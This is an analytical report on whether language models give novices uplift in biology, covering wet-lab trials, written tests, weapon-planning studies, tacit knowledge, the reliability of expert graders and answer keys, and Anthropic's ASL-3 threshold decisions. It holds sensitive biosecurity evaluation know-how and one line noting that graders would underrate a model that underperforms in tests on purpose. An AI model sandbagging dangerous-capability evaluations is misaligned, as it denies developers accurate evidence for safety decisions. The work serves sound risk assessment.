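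Over 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on five harmless tasks: measuring tiny volumes, growing cells, joining pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring an amount of RNA. The middle three formed a core sequence that stands in for making a virus from its genetic code. The organisers gave participants only the goal of each task. Participants had to find a method and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Two couriers mixed the groups' samples before passing them on, so the assessors couldn't tell which group a sample came from.

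The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, because Active Site provided a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, and nobody had to use the product of one task in the next. It was harder in other ways, because participants could not ask another person for help, study between sessions or continue after eight weeks.

### Four successes against five

| Outcome | With a model | Internet only | Ratio |
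|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 |
| Growing cells | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 1.25 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 |

Hong and colleagues chose completion of all three core tasks as their main measure before the trial. The ratio of 0.79 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with the models cutting a novice's chance of success by three quarters or more than doubling it.

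With so few successes, the ratio would have been 1.38 if three more members of the model group had finished. Chance can also hide a real effect. If 4% of novices would succeed with the internet and 8% with a model, groups of this size would average about three and six successes, but the model group would do no better than the internet group in about 18% of trials.

Hong and colleagues planned the trial on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would finish. Specialists and experienced forecasters predicted 12% for the internet group and 27% for the model group. Both sets of figures were far too high. Because so few people in the internet group finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. A similar trial would need about 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance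 of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* says the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". That is true if "large" refers to the difference in percentage points. A rough 95% interval for it runs from −9 to +6 points, so the 21.6-point rise that the organisers had planned for is very unlikely. But their plan also implied a ratio of 2.15, which is well within the interval for the ratio. A doubling from a low base could still matter to a developer because there are so many novices.

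### Signs of partial help

Models seem to have helped most with growing cells. Among all participants, the difference between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059) on a one-sided test for a benefit. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, it was significant (p = 0.025). This second result is less trustworthy than its p-value suggests, because the regular attenders in each group may differ in ways that random assignment no longer balances. Hong and colleagues also tested several tasks without correcting for the number of tests. Still, the model group succeeded about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts, which makes a real benefit more plausible.

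After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to a language model multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% probability of any benefit. This is probably the best single estimate from the trial, but it deserves less confidence than one from an analysis planned in advance.

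The model group also got further through the tasks. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and 21 of these were each completed by more people in the model group, the exception being the final step of joining the DNA. The steps are not independent evidence, because someone who never starts a task fails every step in it. A model that only got more people started would therefore raise completion at every step. Getting started still matters, because someone who has begun can keep trying after the eight weeks end.

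Between the second week and the eighth, participants with a model came to think it had helped them less, while participants without one became more convinced that it would have helped. The two groups reported similar effort and frustration, so the model users' disappointment was probably not just a reaction to hard tasks.

### Much better answers on written tasks

Zhang and colleagues, from the data company Scale AI and SecureBio, tested novices on eight sets of biology questions and computer tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people with backgrounds outside science answered the written questions, alternating between using models and using the internet alone. Forty-seven other people, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did the longer computer tasks. Each usually did one task, either with models or with the internet alone.

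Access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a factor of about three and a half. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but that figure appears to be a ratio of odds. Odds are the number of right answers for each wrong one, so they grow faster than accuracy.

That is still a large gain, and much larger than any in the laboratory trial. Part of it comes from the choice of questions. Novices scored 5.1% on the Virology Capabilities Test with the internet and 27.7% with models, but SecureBio had removed the questions that a web search could answer, so the internet group was bound to do badly.

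Novices with models beat the specialists on three tests, including the virology test (27.7% against 22.2%) and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (41.3% against 31.0%).

As on the molecular biology test, models alone often did better than novices using them. On LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions from FutureHouse, models alone scored 60.5% and novices with models scored 42.2%. Novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, novices with models scored 27.8%, higher than the best model alone at 21.1%. Some participants had found questions from both tests online, so the scores on these two tests are less reliable than the others.

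Models gave novices no benefit on one task, a long virology exercise based on a scientific paper. Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the paper, and novices without a model scored 58%, against 53% for those with one. The researchers think the paper removed most of the work a model would have done, which was finding the right literature. The result is hard to interpret because they also accidentally left out a required part of the instructions, and some models refused to answer. If their explanation is right, models help novices most with finding information, and help less once novices have a good source.

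The study also shows how poorly novices can judge what they have been told. When participants said they were completely certain of an answer, those with models were right about 45% of the time and those without were right about 35% of the time. Confident mistakes matter more in a laboratory, where one can waste a week of work, than on a written test, where it loses a single question.

### Written plans

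Planning an experiment is a step between answering questions and doing the experiment. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) described in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* a study in which non-experts wrote instructions for producing a virus in the laboratory. Those with leading models had 4.7 times the odds (interval 2.8 to 7.9) of writing a feasible set of instructions compared with those using the internet alone.

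How much this raises the chance of success depends on what share of people succeed without a model, which AISI does not give. If 10% of the internet group wrote feasible instructions, about 34% of the model group would have done so. If 50% did, about 82% of the model group would have. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* describes the result as "almost five times more likely", which is roughly right only if feasible instructions are rare without a model.

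AISI scores instructions of this kind out of ten, and a score below five means at least one essential part is missing. Its researchers then followed some of the instructions in a laboratory to check that the scores predicted what would work. That makes the result more convincing than readers' scores alone, but it doesn't show that the people who wrote the instructions could have carried them out.

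AISI also has laboratory evidence, and Transformer quotes its conclusion that "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks when given access to an LLM". This matters if people had assumed that novices could not do such work at all. However, the conclusion includes no comparison with novices using the internet alone, and in Active Site's trial more than half the novices without a model succeeded at growing cells.

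Anthropic has tested novices on a different kind of plan, one for acquiring a biological weapon. Zhang and colleagues write that Anthropic's trials with Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 found notable uplift, which contributed to the stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4. They also note that earlier uplift studies were small, some with only eight to ten participants. In a group that small, one unusually able person can shift the average by several points. Anthropic said that even the best plan from its early 2025 work contained mistakes that would have made it fail in practice.

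The earliest trials are now mostly of historical interest. In a 2024 RAND study by Mouton, Lucas and Guest, teams with a language model wrote attack plans that were no more viable than those of teams with the internet alone. The models were publicly available and refused some of the teams' requests. OpenAI's *Building an Early Warning System for LLM-aided Biological Threat Creation*, published the same year, tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and scored their answers on a ten-point scale. Access to GPT-4 produced the following gains.

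| | Accuracy | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | +0.88 | +0.82 |
| Students | +0.25 | +0.41 |

None of these gains was statistically significant, and much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4. We would expect this pattern if people who already know the subject can make better use of imperfect advice, but the study was too small to show that experts really gained more than students.

### Why better answers did not become finished experiments

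Low statistical power explains part of the gap between written and laboratory results, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. Written studies can collect dozens of answers from each person, whereas Active Site's main measure gave one result per person, nearly always failure. This can explain why Hong and colleagues found no significant effect. The estimate of 1.42 for a typical laboratory task has an interval that extends to 2.62, but the estimate itself is well below the gain in the written study.

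Wrong advice explains more of why the models didn't help novices. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, with colleagues from SecureBio and RAND, November 2026) re-examines the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks, concentrating on the DNA task. Before doing anything by hand, participants had to work out which pieces of DNA to join and by what method. Someone can solve this problem entirely on a computer, so a language model ought to be able to help.

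The notebooks showed that many people in the model group had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of them right, and then used the wrong ones. Only 33 used the right pieces in their last attempt, and four of those chose the wrong method. The original analysis had made this look like a failure of practical skill, because 56 of the 60 people in the group who requested materials had requested the right ones, and only 12 went on to make the correct product.

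| Model group, DNA task | People |
|---|---|
| Assigned to the group | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used a workable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

So the success rate among people with a workable plan was 41% (12 of 29), rather than 21% (12 of 56). If all 60 had started with a workable plan and done equally well, about 25 would have succeeded, twice as many as actually did. That estimate is probably too high, because people who spotted the right pieces may also have been more careful at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues partly recognise this when they say the rate "could be as high as 41%". The result is still strong evidence that better advice would have helped, since nobody can complete the task with the wrong pieces.

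The DNA task was also the only one of the five in which the internet group succeeded more often. Bad advice from models may have cancelled out the benefit of good advice. Novices do better on written tests when they defer to a model, but a participant who trusted the model completely on this task in 2025 could have spent weeks assembling the wrong thing.

Hong and colleagues suggest another explanation, which is that novices did not know how to use the models well. All participants had four hours of training, and those in the model group sent an average of 23 messages a day, but 40% of them never uploaded a picture. That seems a serious omission, because a picture of a dish of cells may show what has gone wrong. However, neither heavier use nor more pictures predicted success at growing cells. Either the amount of use matters less than its quality, or people who were struggling used the models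 more, which would hide a benefit from heavier use.

A novice's poor use of a model and the model's poor advice are partly the same problem. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models did much worse than 2026 models on badly written questions. Benchmark questions already include the details a beginner might leave out. If newer models can infer what a beginner meant to ask, his inexperience will hold him back less, even if he never gets better at using them.

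### How much has to be learned by hand

The remaining explanation is tacit knowledge. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a small pilot with volunteers at Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. It starts from the view that an untrained person often lacks skill more than knowledge. Hong and colleagues partly support this view. They think keeping samples clean and judging by eye whether cells are healthy may be easier to learn from a demonstration than from text, which would explain why both groups rated YouTube so highly.

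The ratings can also support the opposite view. If free videos teach manual skills well, those skills are less of a barrier than people assume. Both groups could use YouTube, so whatever they learned from it would raise both groups' success rates without raising the uplift from a model.

*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock, Mak and four colleagues, SecureBio, October 2026) makes the fullest case against the barrier. It argues that people use "tacit knowledge" for very different skills, from holding a measuring instrument to diagnosing a failure that no one has seen before, and proposes sorting these skills by how long they take to acquire.

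| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues concede that the expert judgment at the bottom of the table is a real barrier for novices, but they argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills at the top. Those skills are common. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, about 7,500 students take part each year in an international competition to engineer organisms, and some teenagers have grown gene-edited bacteria at home. They add that training materials are easy to find and that many procedures tolerate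 mistakes.

These numbers show that many people can learn basic laboratory work, but not that they can learn it alone, since most of the students had teachers and those in the competition work in teams. The numbers still matter for safety policies because Anthropic and OpenAI both define novices to include biology graduates. Many graduates will already have practised the basic techniques on their courses, so they would need less help from a model at the bench than Active Site's participants, most of whom had not finished a degree.

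Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues the other side in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), drawing on the history of weapons programmes. She argues that even states with money and trained scientists struggled, because much of the know-how they needed belonged to teams that had worked together for years and was hard to transfer to other people or places. If she is right, a single novice with a model would lack something that neither practice nor written advice can easily replace. But states usually wanted weapons they could produce in quantity, store and use reliably, and someone who wanted less might not face all of the same difficulties.

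Active Site's trial offers evidence for both sides. In the group without a model, 55% learned to grow cells within eight weeks without a teacher. Hong and colleagues call this much higher than expected, because people traditionally learn the task from a mentor, although they had assumed 53% when planning the trial. The result fits Jia and colleagues' claim that basic skills take weeks to learn. However, 17 of the 29 people who had a workable plan for the DNA task failed to complete it. Some may have run out of time, but practical difficulty must explain many of the other failures.

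Tacit knowledge slowed novices down without stopping all of them, and we overstate its role if we count every failure in the trial as a failure of skill. The two sides mainly disagree about how much expert judgment the easiest dangerous route requires. A harmless trial can't settle that, and nobody could responsibly publish a full demonstration. The case that tacit knowledge is a weak barrier therefore depends partly on the judgment of specialists who have thought about the route in private. Jia and colleagues have about 60 years of laboratory experience between them, which makes their view worth taking seriously, but that experience may also make the basic skills look easier than they are for a beginner.

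### What newer models change

Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models. The closest substitute is the comparison by Rodriguez and colleagues, who report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants in the DNA task. They expect future trials to find more uplift, which is reasonable because removing a cause of failure should help more people succeed. How many more depends on where those people would get stuck next, which only a trial with people can show.

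Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial in which biologists with doctorates planned a catastrophic biological scenario on paper. Those with the model earned 64% of the available marks, compared with 37% for those with only the internet, a statistically significant difference. No plan was fully viable. The trial shows that a 2026 model can substantially improve the written work of people who already know the field. It provides little evidence about novices and none about whether either group could carry out its plans.

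Tests of models working on their own suggest that they still lack some practical judgment. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five leading models the records from 20 real cases in drug discovery and genomics in which a laboratory had to choose its next experiment. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the marking criteria. The test comes from a company, Gamow Labs, and answers are marked against the laboratory's actual decision, so a model could lose marks for a different choice that would have worked just as well.

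A single sentence of guidance improved the models' answers, which Reilly and colleagues take as a sign that the models had the relevant knowledge but did not use it. A beginner would rarely know which sentence to add. However, the tasks come from research, where the right next step is often unclear, and a novice who follows an established method for a known agent should face fewer such decisions.

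OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces a test of 100 routine tasks based on raw experimental data. OpenAI built it because existing benchmarks often use charts and images that scientists selected for publication, which may be much clearer than what someone sees at the bench. A novice's photograph of a failed experiment is likely to be less clear still. The model has to give useful advice even when the photograph is out of focus, shows the wrong part of the sample, or comes with a mistaken description.

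## Whether experts can still grade what models write

Zhang and colleagues say in the introduction to their study of novices that experts are becoming unable to judge language models reliably. If they are right, specialists may be unable to verify a dangerous ability when it first matters. But they make the claim in passing, to explain why people will find it hard to learn to use models well. Their experiments measured how well people and models answer questions, not how well experts grade the answers.

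Whether the claim is true depends on what the experts have to do. Developers can ask specialists to do four different things:

- score answers against an answer key;
- mark a written plan by a rubric, which is a list of points that the plan should contain;
- judge open-ended work for which nobody has written a key;
- predict what a novice could do with an answer.

Specialists seem to agree with one another moderately well when they have a rubric, and less well when they judge a piece of work without one. Predicting what a novice could do is the task most relevant to the novice threshold, and specialists cannot do it reliably just by reading a model's answer, however much virology they know.

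### Errors in answer keys

Experts write and review the key to a multiple-choice test, so the scores are only as reliable as that work.

The answer key to Humanity's Last Exam, the set of very hard questions that Zhang and colleagues used, has been checked several times. Phan, Gatti and colleagues, who describe the test in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), did not expect reviewers to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes. They report that experts disagreed with the answer key on 15.4% of questions overall. In biology, chemistry and health, the rate was about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to count as disagreement.

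A 2025 FutureHouse audit found a higher rate, judging about 29% of the biology and chemistry answers incorrect or misleading in light of published research, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The audit combined human review with AI analysis. The 29% and the 18% measure different things, because an expert may agree with the answer key even when a published paper contradicts it, and papers are sometimes wrong. Between a sixth and a third of the answers in these subjects seem doubtful.

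In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) rechecked all 2,500 questions for the Chinese company Alibaba. They passed 668 unchanged, corrected 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some corrections changed only the explanation that accompanies an answer, which does not affect scores, so these counts make the problem look worse than it is. Among the biology and medicine questions that did not pass unchanged, 38% had a wrong answer. The rate for all biology and medicine questions must be lower, which is consistent with the other two checks.

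After the corrections, GPT-5.2's score rose from 14% to 52% on the questions where Zhai and colleagues had changed the problem or the answer. Across the whole test, models typically gained 7 to 10 percentage points. Some of these gains may be artificial, because the team used models to help find faulty questions and suggest repairs, which could have biased the new answer key towards the answers models tend to give.

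Careless reviewing only partly explains the many errors. Humanity's Last Exam kept questions that leading models got wrong, and a correct answer is marked wrong when the answer key is wrong. Suppose, as an invented example, that 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong keys. If models answer 70% of the 950 sound questions correctly, 285 of those stay in the exam. All 50 faulty questions stay too, because the models' answers don't match the keys. This filtering alone raises the error rate from 5% to about 15%.

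The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) might have a milder form of the same problem. SecureBio dropped questions that non-experts could answer, but a question with a wrong answer key would usually stay in. Other experts had already reviewed each question, though, which should have removed many of the faulty ones.

Errors in an answer key mostly make a model look less capable, and so less dangerous, than it is. If a fifth of the key's answers are wrong, a model that gets 95% of the other questions right and never matches a wrong answer scores only 76%. A developer might think the model still had a lot to learn, when a model that answered every question correctly would score only 80%.

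### Marking plans by rubric

Two specialists using the same rubric can disagree about whether a plan meets a given criterion. Researchers often measure the specialists' agreement with a statistic called kappa, which is 0 if they agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. In *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional reasoning outside biology, pairs of experts graded models' answers to 101 tasks and reached a kappa of 0.59.

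If about half the points deserved a mark, a kappa of 0.59 would mean that the experts agreed on about 80% of the points. If they were also equally accurate and made their mistakes independently, each would be right about 88% of the time. If they tended to make the same mistakes, they would be right less often, because more of their agreement would be on wrong verdicts.

Experts agree more about models than about individual answers. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), two experts marked how well models reasoned about planned experiments. On predictive reasoning, one part of the rubric, their marks had a correlation of 0.94 for the models' average scores but 0.65 for single answers. Averaging removes much of the noise, so two experts can agree on which model is better while disagreeing about whether a particular plan is good.

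Most decisions about thresholds depend on the average score, because a developer wants to know what the model can usually do. *LabCompiler* (2026), a study of how well AI systems handle laboratory protocols, had pairs of experts mark a sample of the responses without seeing each other's marks or those of the grading models. The experts' average scores were within two percentage points of the grading models' averages. That is reassuring about the averages, but it doesn't show that markers agreed on individual answers. If one marker passed half the answers and another passed only the other half, both would report an average of 50% but disagree on every answer.

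The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices wrote plans with the help of either Beam, an unreleased model, or another model, Kimi K3. One specialist marked the plans, and the Beam group did worse. This result depends largely on the specialist's opinion of one plan in the Kimi group, which scored 56, about 85% of that group's combined score. If the specialist had given that plan 28 instead, the group's total would have fallen by more than 40%. The report acknowledges that the result is not statistically significant.

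Gupta and colleagues had four to six specialists mark each plan. At least two were technical experts, who typically had or nearly had a doctorate in the relevant field. At least two others knew how terrorists and other violent groups operate, either from research or from long careers in the military, intelligence or the police. This is much better than having one marker, but there may still be only two or three people well qualified to judge any given point, since a retired intelligence officer may know little about growing cells.

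Readers can weigh such results only if they know who did the grading. *STREAM (ChemBio)* calls for model reports to state, at a minimum, the graders' specific qualifications. It gives full credit only to reports that also state the number of graders and how the developer recruited them.

Agreement between graders does not prove that a plan would work. AISI checked this more directly by having its researchers go into a laboratory and follow some of the written instructions they had scored. More developers should do the same with harmless procedures, because otherwise plans could score well simply by containing what experts expect to see.

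### Work that nobody has written a key for

With a rubric, somebody has already decided what a good answer should contain. Without one, the grader has to decide that as well.

*Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open research problems, asks scientists for this kind of judgment. Each scientist reads three AI-written papers that follow up the scientist's own published work, and says whether any of them comes near the original in quality or impact. Few people could be better qualified to grade these papers. The organisers then compare the scientist's criticisms with the benchmark's automated marking, which uses a rubric written before the scientist saw the papers. They count how many of the criticisms the rubric covers and, for those, how often the automated verdict matches the scientist's. The first count matters because a rubric can leave out a serious fault that nobody anticipated,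 and even careful marking against that rubric will miss it.

Experts often disagree when they appraise research, even research written by people. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), three experts answered multiple-choice questions about published research on microbes and cancer. At least two gave the same answer to 92% of the questions. But Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.34, which the paper describes as poor.

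The 92% and the alpha of 0.34 describe the same answers. The 92% overstates agreement because two people out of three can easily match by chance. If all three guessed on a question with three options, at least two would match 78% of the time, and with two options, at least two always would. The paper argues that alpha understates agreement with so few experts, because one different response lowers it a great deal. This argument has some merit, but 0.34 is still well below the kappa of 0.59 in PRBench. The tasks were too different for the gap to show how much a rubric helps.

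People wrote the papers in that study, so the disagreement cannot have arisen because models became too capable for experts to grade. Some of the difficulty in grading existed before the models did, and a dispute about a model's answer therefore does not necessarily mean that the model has surpassed the experts.

Long outputs add a newer problem, because an agent may take hundreds of steps and somebody has to read the record. If a specialist needs 20 minutes to check one page of technical work properly, 100 pages would take more than 30 hours, and most reviewers would start to skim well before the end.

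*BIABench* (2026) tests agents on the analysis of microscope images. An expert used a rubric to score the process agents followed in 20 runs, and the benchmark separately scored the results. The correlation between the two sets of scores was −0.03. Five runs almost completely failed, scoring below 0.1 for their results, but the expert gave them between 0.74 and 0.82 for process.

The expert's marks therefore did not distinguish the runs that failed from those that succeeded. With only 20 runs the estimate is imprecise, and the 95% interval for the correlation extends to 0.31, so a modest relationship is possible. The rubric may also be part of the problem, because the runs passed nearly all of its most important items, and those items could therefore do little to separate good runs from bad ones. Even so, the result is a reason not to approve a long piece of work just because each step looks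 sensible.

### What a novice could do with an answer

So far this section has covered the quality of an answer, which a specialist can at least try to judge by reading it, but how useful the answer would be to novices depends on what they can do with it.

If a bread recipe says to knead the dough until it is ready, an experienced baker sees nothing missing because she knows how ready dough feels, but a beginner doesn't know when to stop. The baker can judge well whether the recipe is correct, but her experience makes her overlook the gap. A virologist reading a model's advice is in the same position, and a second virologist would probably overlook the same things.

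Experts can also underestimate the danger. A specialist who spent years learning a technique from a mentor may assume that nobody could learn it alone, when a determined beginner could pick it up from videos in a few weeks. A specialist who correctly marks an answer as wrong may also miss its danger, because a flawed answer can still help a novice if it gets him started and he later notices the mistake.

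None of the agreement rates above applies to this task. Two virologists could agree that an answer was accurate and complete, yet both be wrong about what a biology graduate could do with it. The graders in the study by Gupta and colleagues come closer because they estimate each plan's chance of success, but that chance depends on who carries out the plan.

A little evidence suggests that experts find such predictions hard. Before the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, specialists and forecasters expected 27% of the novices with a model to finish the core tasks, and about 5% did. But they were predicting the result for a group, so we can't tell from their error how well a specialist could judge a particular piece of advice.

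Novices are not reliable judges of what helps them either. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, participants most often named explanations of concepts as the most useful thing a model gave them, and only 12% named error detection. But access to models appeared to raise by 37 percentage points the share of responses in which someone corrected a major error, and had no significant effect on how often participants explained things for themselves. Zhang and colleagues suggest that error correction may account for more of the improvement than explanation does. This is tentative, because a model classified the responses and the interval for the 37-point increase runs from about 6 to 67. It is still a good reason to measure what people achieve instead of asking them what helped.

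Researchers could test specialists on this task with existing data. Hong and colleagues recorded their participants' conversations with the models and whether each participant succeeded. Specialists could read the conversations without knowing the outcomes and predict which participants had managed to grow cells. About 69% of the people with a model did, so specialists would have to be right more often than that to show useful skill, because predicting success for everyone would be equally accurate.

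Zhang and colleagues describe an ability that experts are losing as models improve. Predicting what novices can do with an answer is a different case, because reading the answer would not have been enough to predict that even with the weakest early chatbots. A developer who relies on specialists' opinions of written advice to decide whether novices could use it can't fix this problem by adding more expert graders.

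### Whether checking is easier than producing

People can often check an answer they could not have found themselves. A sudoku puzzle may take half an hour to solve and a minute to check. Some biological work is similar. If a model proposes a set of DNA pieces that should fit together, a computer can quickly confirm whether they do, even if the person running the check could not have chosen the pieces. Specialists could keep grading models on such tasks well after the models had surpassed them.

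Practical advice is usually harder to check. If a model tells a student to wait two more days before moving to the next step, the grader can't verify that from the sentence alone and has to remember a similar case, find a source or try it.

The VCT gives some evidence of how hard grading can be. The virologists who took it only had to pick out the correct statements, which is close to grading. Their scores suggest that they probably judged no more than about 78% of the statements correctly. So on problems this hard, a virologist working alone for half an hour may misjudge more than one statement in five.

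Unlike the virologists, a grader who reads a model's full answer also sees its reasons. The reasons help if they point to something she can look up. They could also mislead her if they are fluent but wrong.

The quality of grading seems to depend heavily on how much time experts have. The reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam had about five minutes for each question and let many wrong answers through. FutureHouse found them later by consulting published research, with help from AI. Its audit shows that quick review fails on hard questions, and it is usually cited as evidence that experts are struggling. It also shows that a slower check can catch mistakes that a quick one misses. A developer who wants reliable grades should therefore have experts grade fewer answers and pay them to spend more hours on each.

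### Panels and shared mistakes

A panel can be more reliable than any of its members. Suppose that three graders each decide whether a piece of advice is sound, that each is right 70% of the time, and that they make their mistakes independently. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are. With p for the chance that one grader is right, the chance that the majority is right is

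p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

For p = 0.7 this is 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784, so the panel is right 78% of the time. But if p is below one half, the panel does worse than a single grader. For p = 0.45 the formula gives 0.091 + 0.334 = 0.425, so the panel is right 43% of the time. Larger panels make both effects stronger.

| Number of graders | Majority right if each is right 70% of the time | Majority right if each is right 45% of the time |
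|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 45% |
| 3 | 78% | 43% |
| 5 | 84% | 41% |
| 15 | 95% | 35% |

The left-hand column looks realistic for hard troubleshooting questions, given how the virologists did on the VCT. In the right-hand column, graders are right less often than if they tossed a coin, which requires a false belief that leads them to the wrong answer. This could happen when a model gives advice that works but contradicts the textbooks. Graders with no opinion would then do better than well-read ones, and a developer who responded to the disagreement by hiring more specialists would make the grading worse.

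In practice, specialists are more likely to judge most answers well and share a misconception about a few, and nobody would be below 50% on everything. Suppose four answers in five are ordinary, and each grader is right about them 80% of the time. The rest involve something the whole field has got wrong, and each grader is right about those only 30% of the time. Each grader is still right 70% of the time overall, but a majority vote of three graders is right 76% of the time, compared with 78% if their mistakes were independent.

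That difference is small, but it grows as the developer adds graders. If the graders' mistakes were independent, a large enough panel would almost always be right. If the graders share the misconception, even a very large panel would be right about all the ordinary answers and wrong about all the misleading ones, so its accuracy could not exceed 80%. Five graders already get most of the available benefit.

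Shared mistakes are also hard to notice, because graders who share a misconception agree with one another. In the example, all three graders give the same wrong verdict on 2.7% of answers when their mistakes are independent, and on about 7.5% with the shared misconception. A developer who treated a unanimous verdict as settled would be wrong almost three times as often as expected, and a high kappa would not reveal the problem.

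Graders are less likely to make the same mistakes if they trained in different laboratories and give their verdicts before they talk to each other. Gupta and colleagues had independent experts grade each plan, and their two kinds of expert probably share fewer misconceptions than four virologists would. But if everybody in the field holds the same mistaken belief, only an experiment or a source of knowledge outside the panel can correct it.

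### Relying less on opinion

Developers can also design tests that need less expert judgment. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that carry out biological tasks on a computer, recommends dividing a long project into a chain of separate tests. Its first choice is automatic scoring, followed by scoring by a model whose reliability has been checked. It describes scoring by human experts as the worst case, and recommends a clear rubric to make it as objective as possible. The main reason for preferring automatic scoring is that it lets evaluators test many models, but it also makes fewer results depend on a specialist's judgment.

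Dividing the work makes each part easier to check, but a project can fail even when every part looks fine, as happened in the BIABench runs. Someone still has to check that each step's output is what the next step needs. Evaluators must also know the parts in advance. Specialists know them for a known weapon but may not for a novel one, so this approach suits the novice threshold better than the expert threshold.

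A laboratory result, such as the proportion of cells still alive in a sample, depends even less on opinion. It is also the best way to find out what novices can do, because researchers measure it instead of predicting it. However, this method works only for harmless stand-in tasks, and it is slow. Hong and colleagues published their results about six months after their trial ended. A result also does not show why participants failed. Researchers had to go back to the participants' notebooks to learn that many failures on the DNA task came from wrong pieces, not from poor bench skills.

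Whoever does the grading, it shows only what a model produced, so graders would underrate a model that underperformed in tests.

Models can help human graders too. Zhai and colleagues had several models attempt each question of Humanity's Last Exam eight times, and flagged questions for another expert review when the models strongly disagreed with the answer key. In PRBench, the better models agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other.

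Other results are less encouraging. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three leading models of that year marked research plans by the same rubric, and their agreement (kappa) was between 0.37 and 0.42, depending on the field. When choosing the better of two plans, some pairs agreed barely more often than chance. Newer models may well do better, but a developer who used only one of these three to mark plans would have got rather different results with either of the others.

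Help would be most valuable in finding serious faults, but these are rare, so agreement rates are least informative about them. In BIABench, the model that marked the runs agreed with the expert on 97% of the critical items. But the expert had failed only 8 of the 221 items, so a marker that passed everything would have agreed on 96%. The model caught four of the eight, so an expert who looked only at what it had flagged would have missed the other four.

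A model used as a grader may also make the same mistakes as the model it is grading, since both have learned from much the same text. It then adds little to a panel, just as another virologist with the same misconception would add little. A model seems most useful as a grader when it gives the expert something she can check herself, such as a contradiction between two steps or a paper that conflicts with the answer.

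## How developers have judged the two thresholds

Anthropic and OpenAI both began to treat the novice threshold as reached in mid-2025, although neither was sure that its model had reached it. By September 2026, neither had judged that a model had reached the expert threshold, but Anthropic was much less sure than a year earlier that its models were still below it.

### Claude Opus 4

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the stronger safeguards that its policy then required at the novice threshold. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* explains that the company had not yet determined whether the model needed them. This was a precautionary determination, a decision to treat a threshold as reached because the developer cannot rule it out. The policy required Anthropic to apply the stronger safeguards unless it could show that a model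 was far enough below the threshold.

Anthropic distinguishes rule-out tests, where a model's failure suggests that it is below the threshold, from rule-in tests, which look for direct evidence that it has crossed the threshold, usually through a trial with people. Most of the tests were rule-out tests, and Opus 4 had mixed results.

| Test | Result for Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic's bar |
|---|---|---|
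| People writing plans with the model or with the internet alone | Ratio of scores 2.53 | 2.8 or less is acceptable; 5 or more is a significant added risk |
| Two long virology tasks done by the model itself | 0.83 and 0.72 | Below 0.5 rules the threshold out; above 0.8 rules it in |
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | Above the virologists' average | The virologists' average, 22.1% |
| Questions about biological weapons, marked by experts | Better than experts on 17 of 33 | 27 of 33 |
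| Four parts of LAB-Bench | Human level or better on three | All four |

In the planning trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Staff at the consultancy Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed rubric. The internet group averaged 25% and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%. The ratio between the two scores was within Anthropic's acceptable range, but the company thought it was too close to the limit to rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

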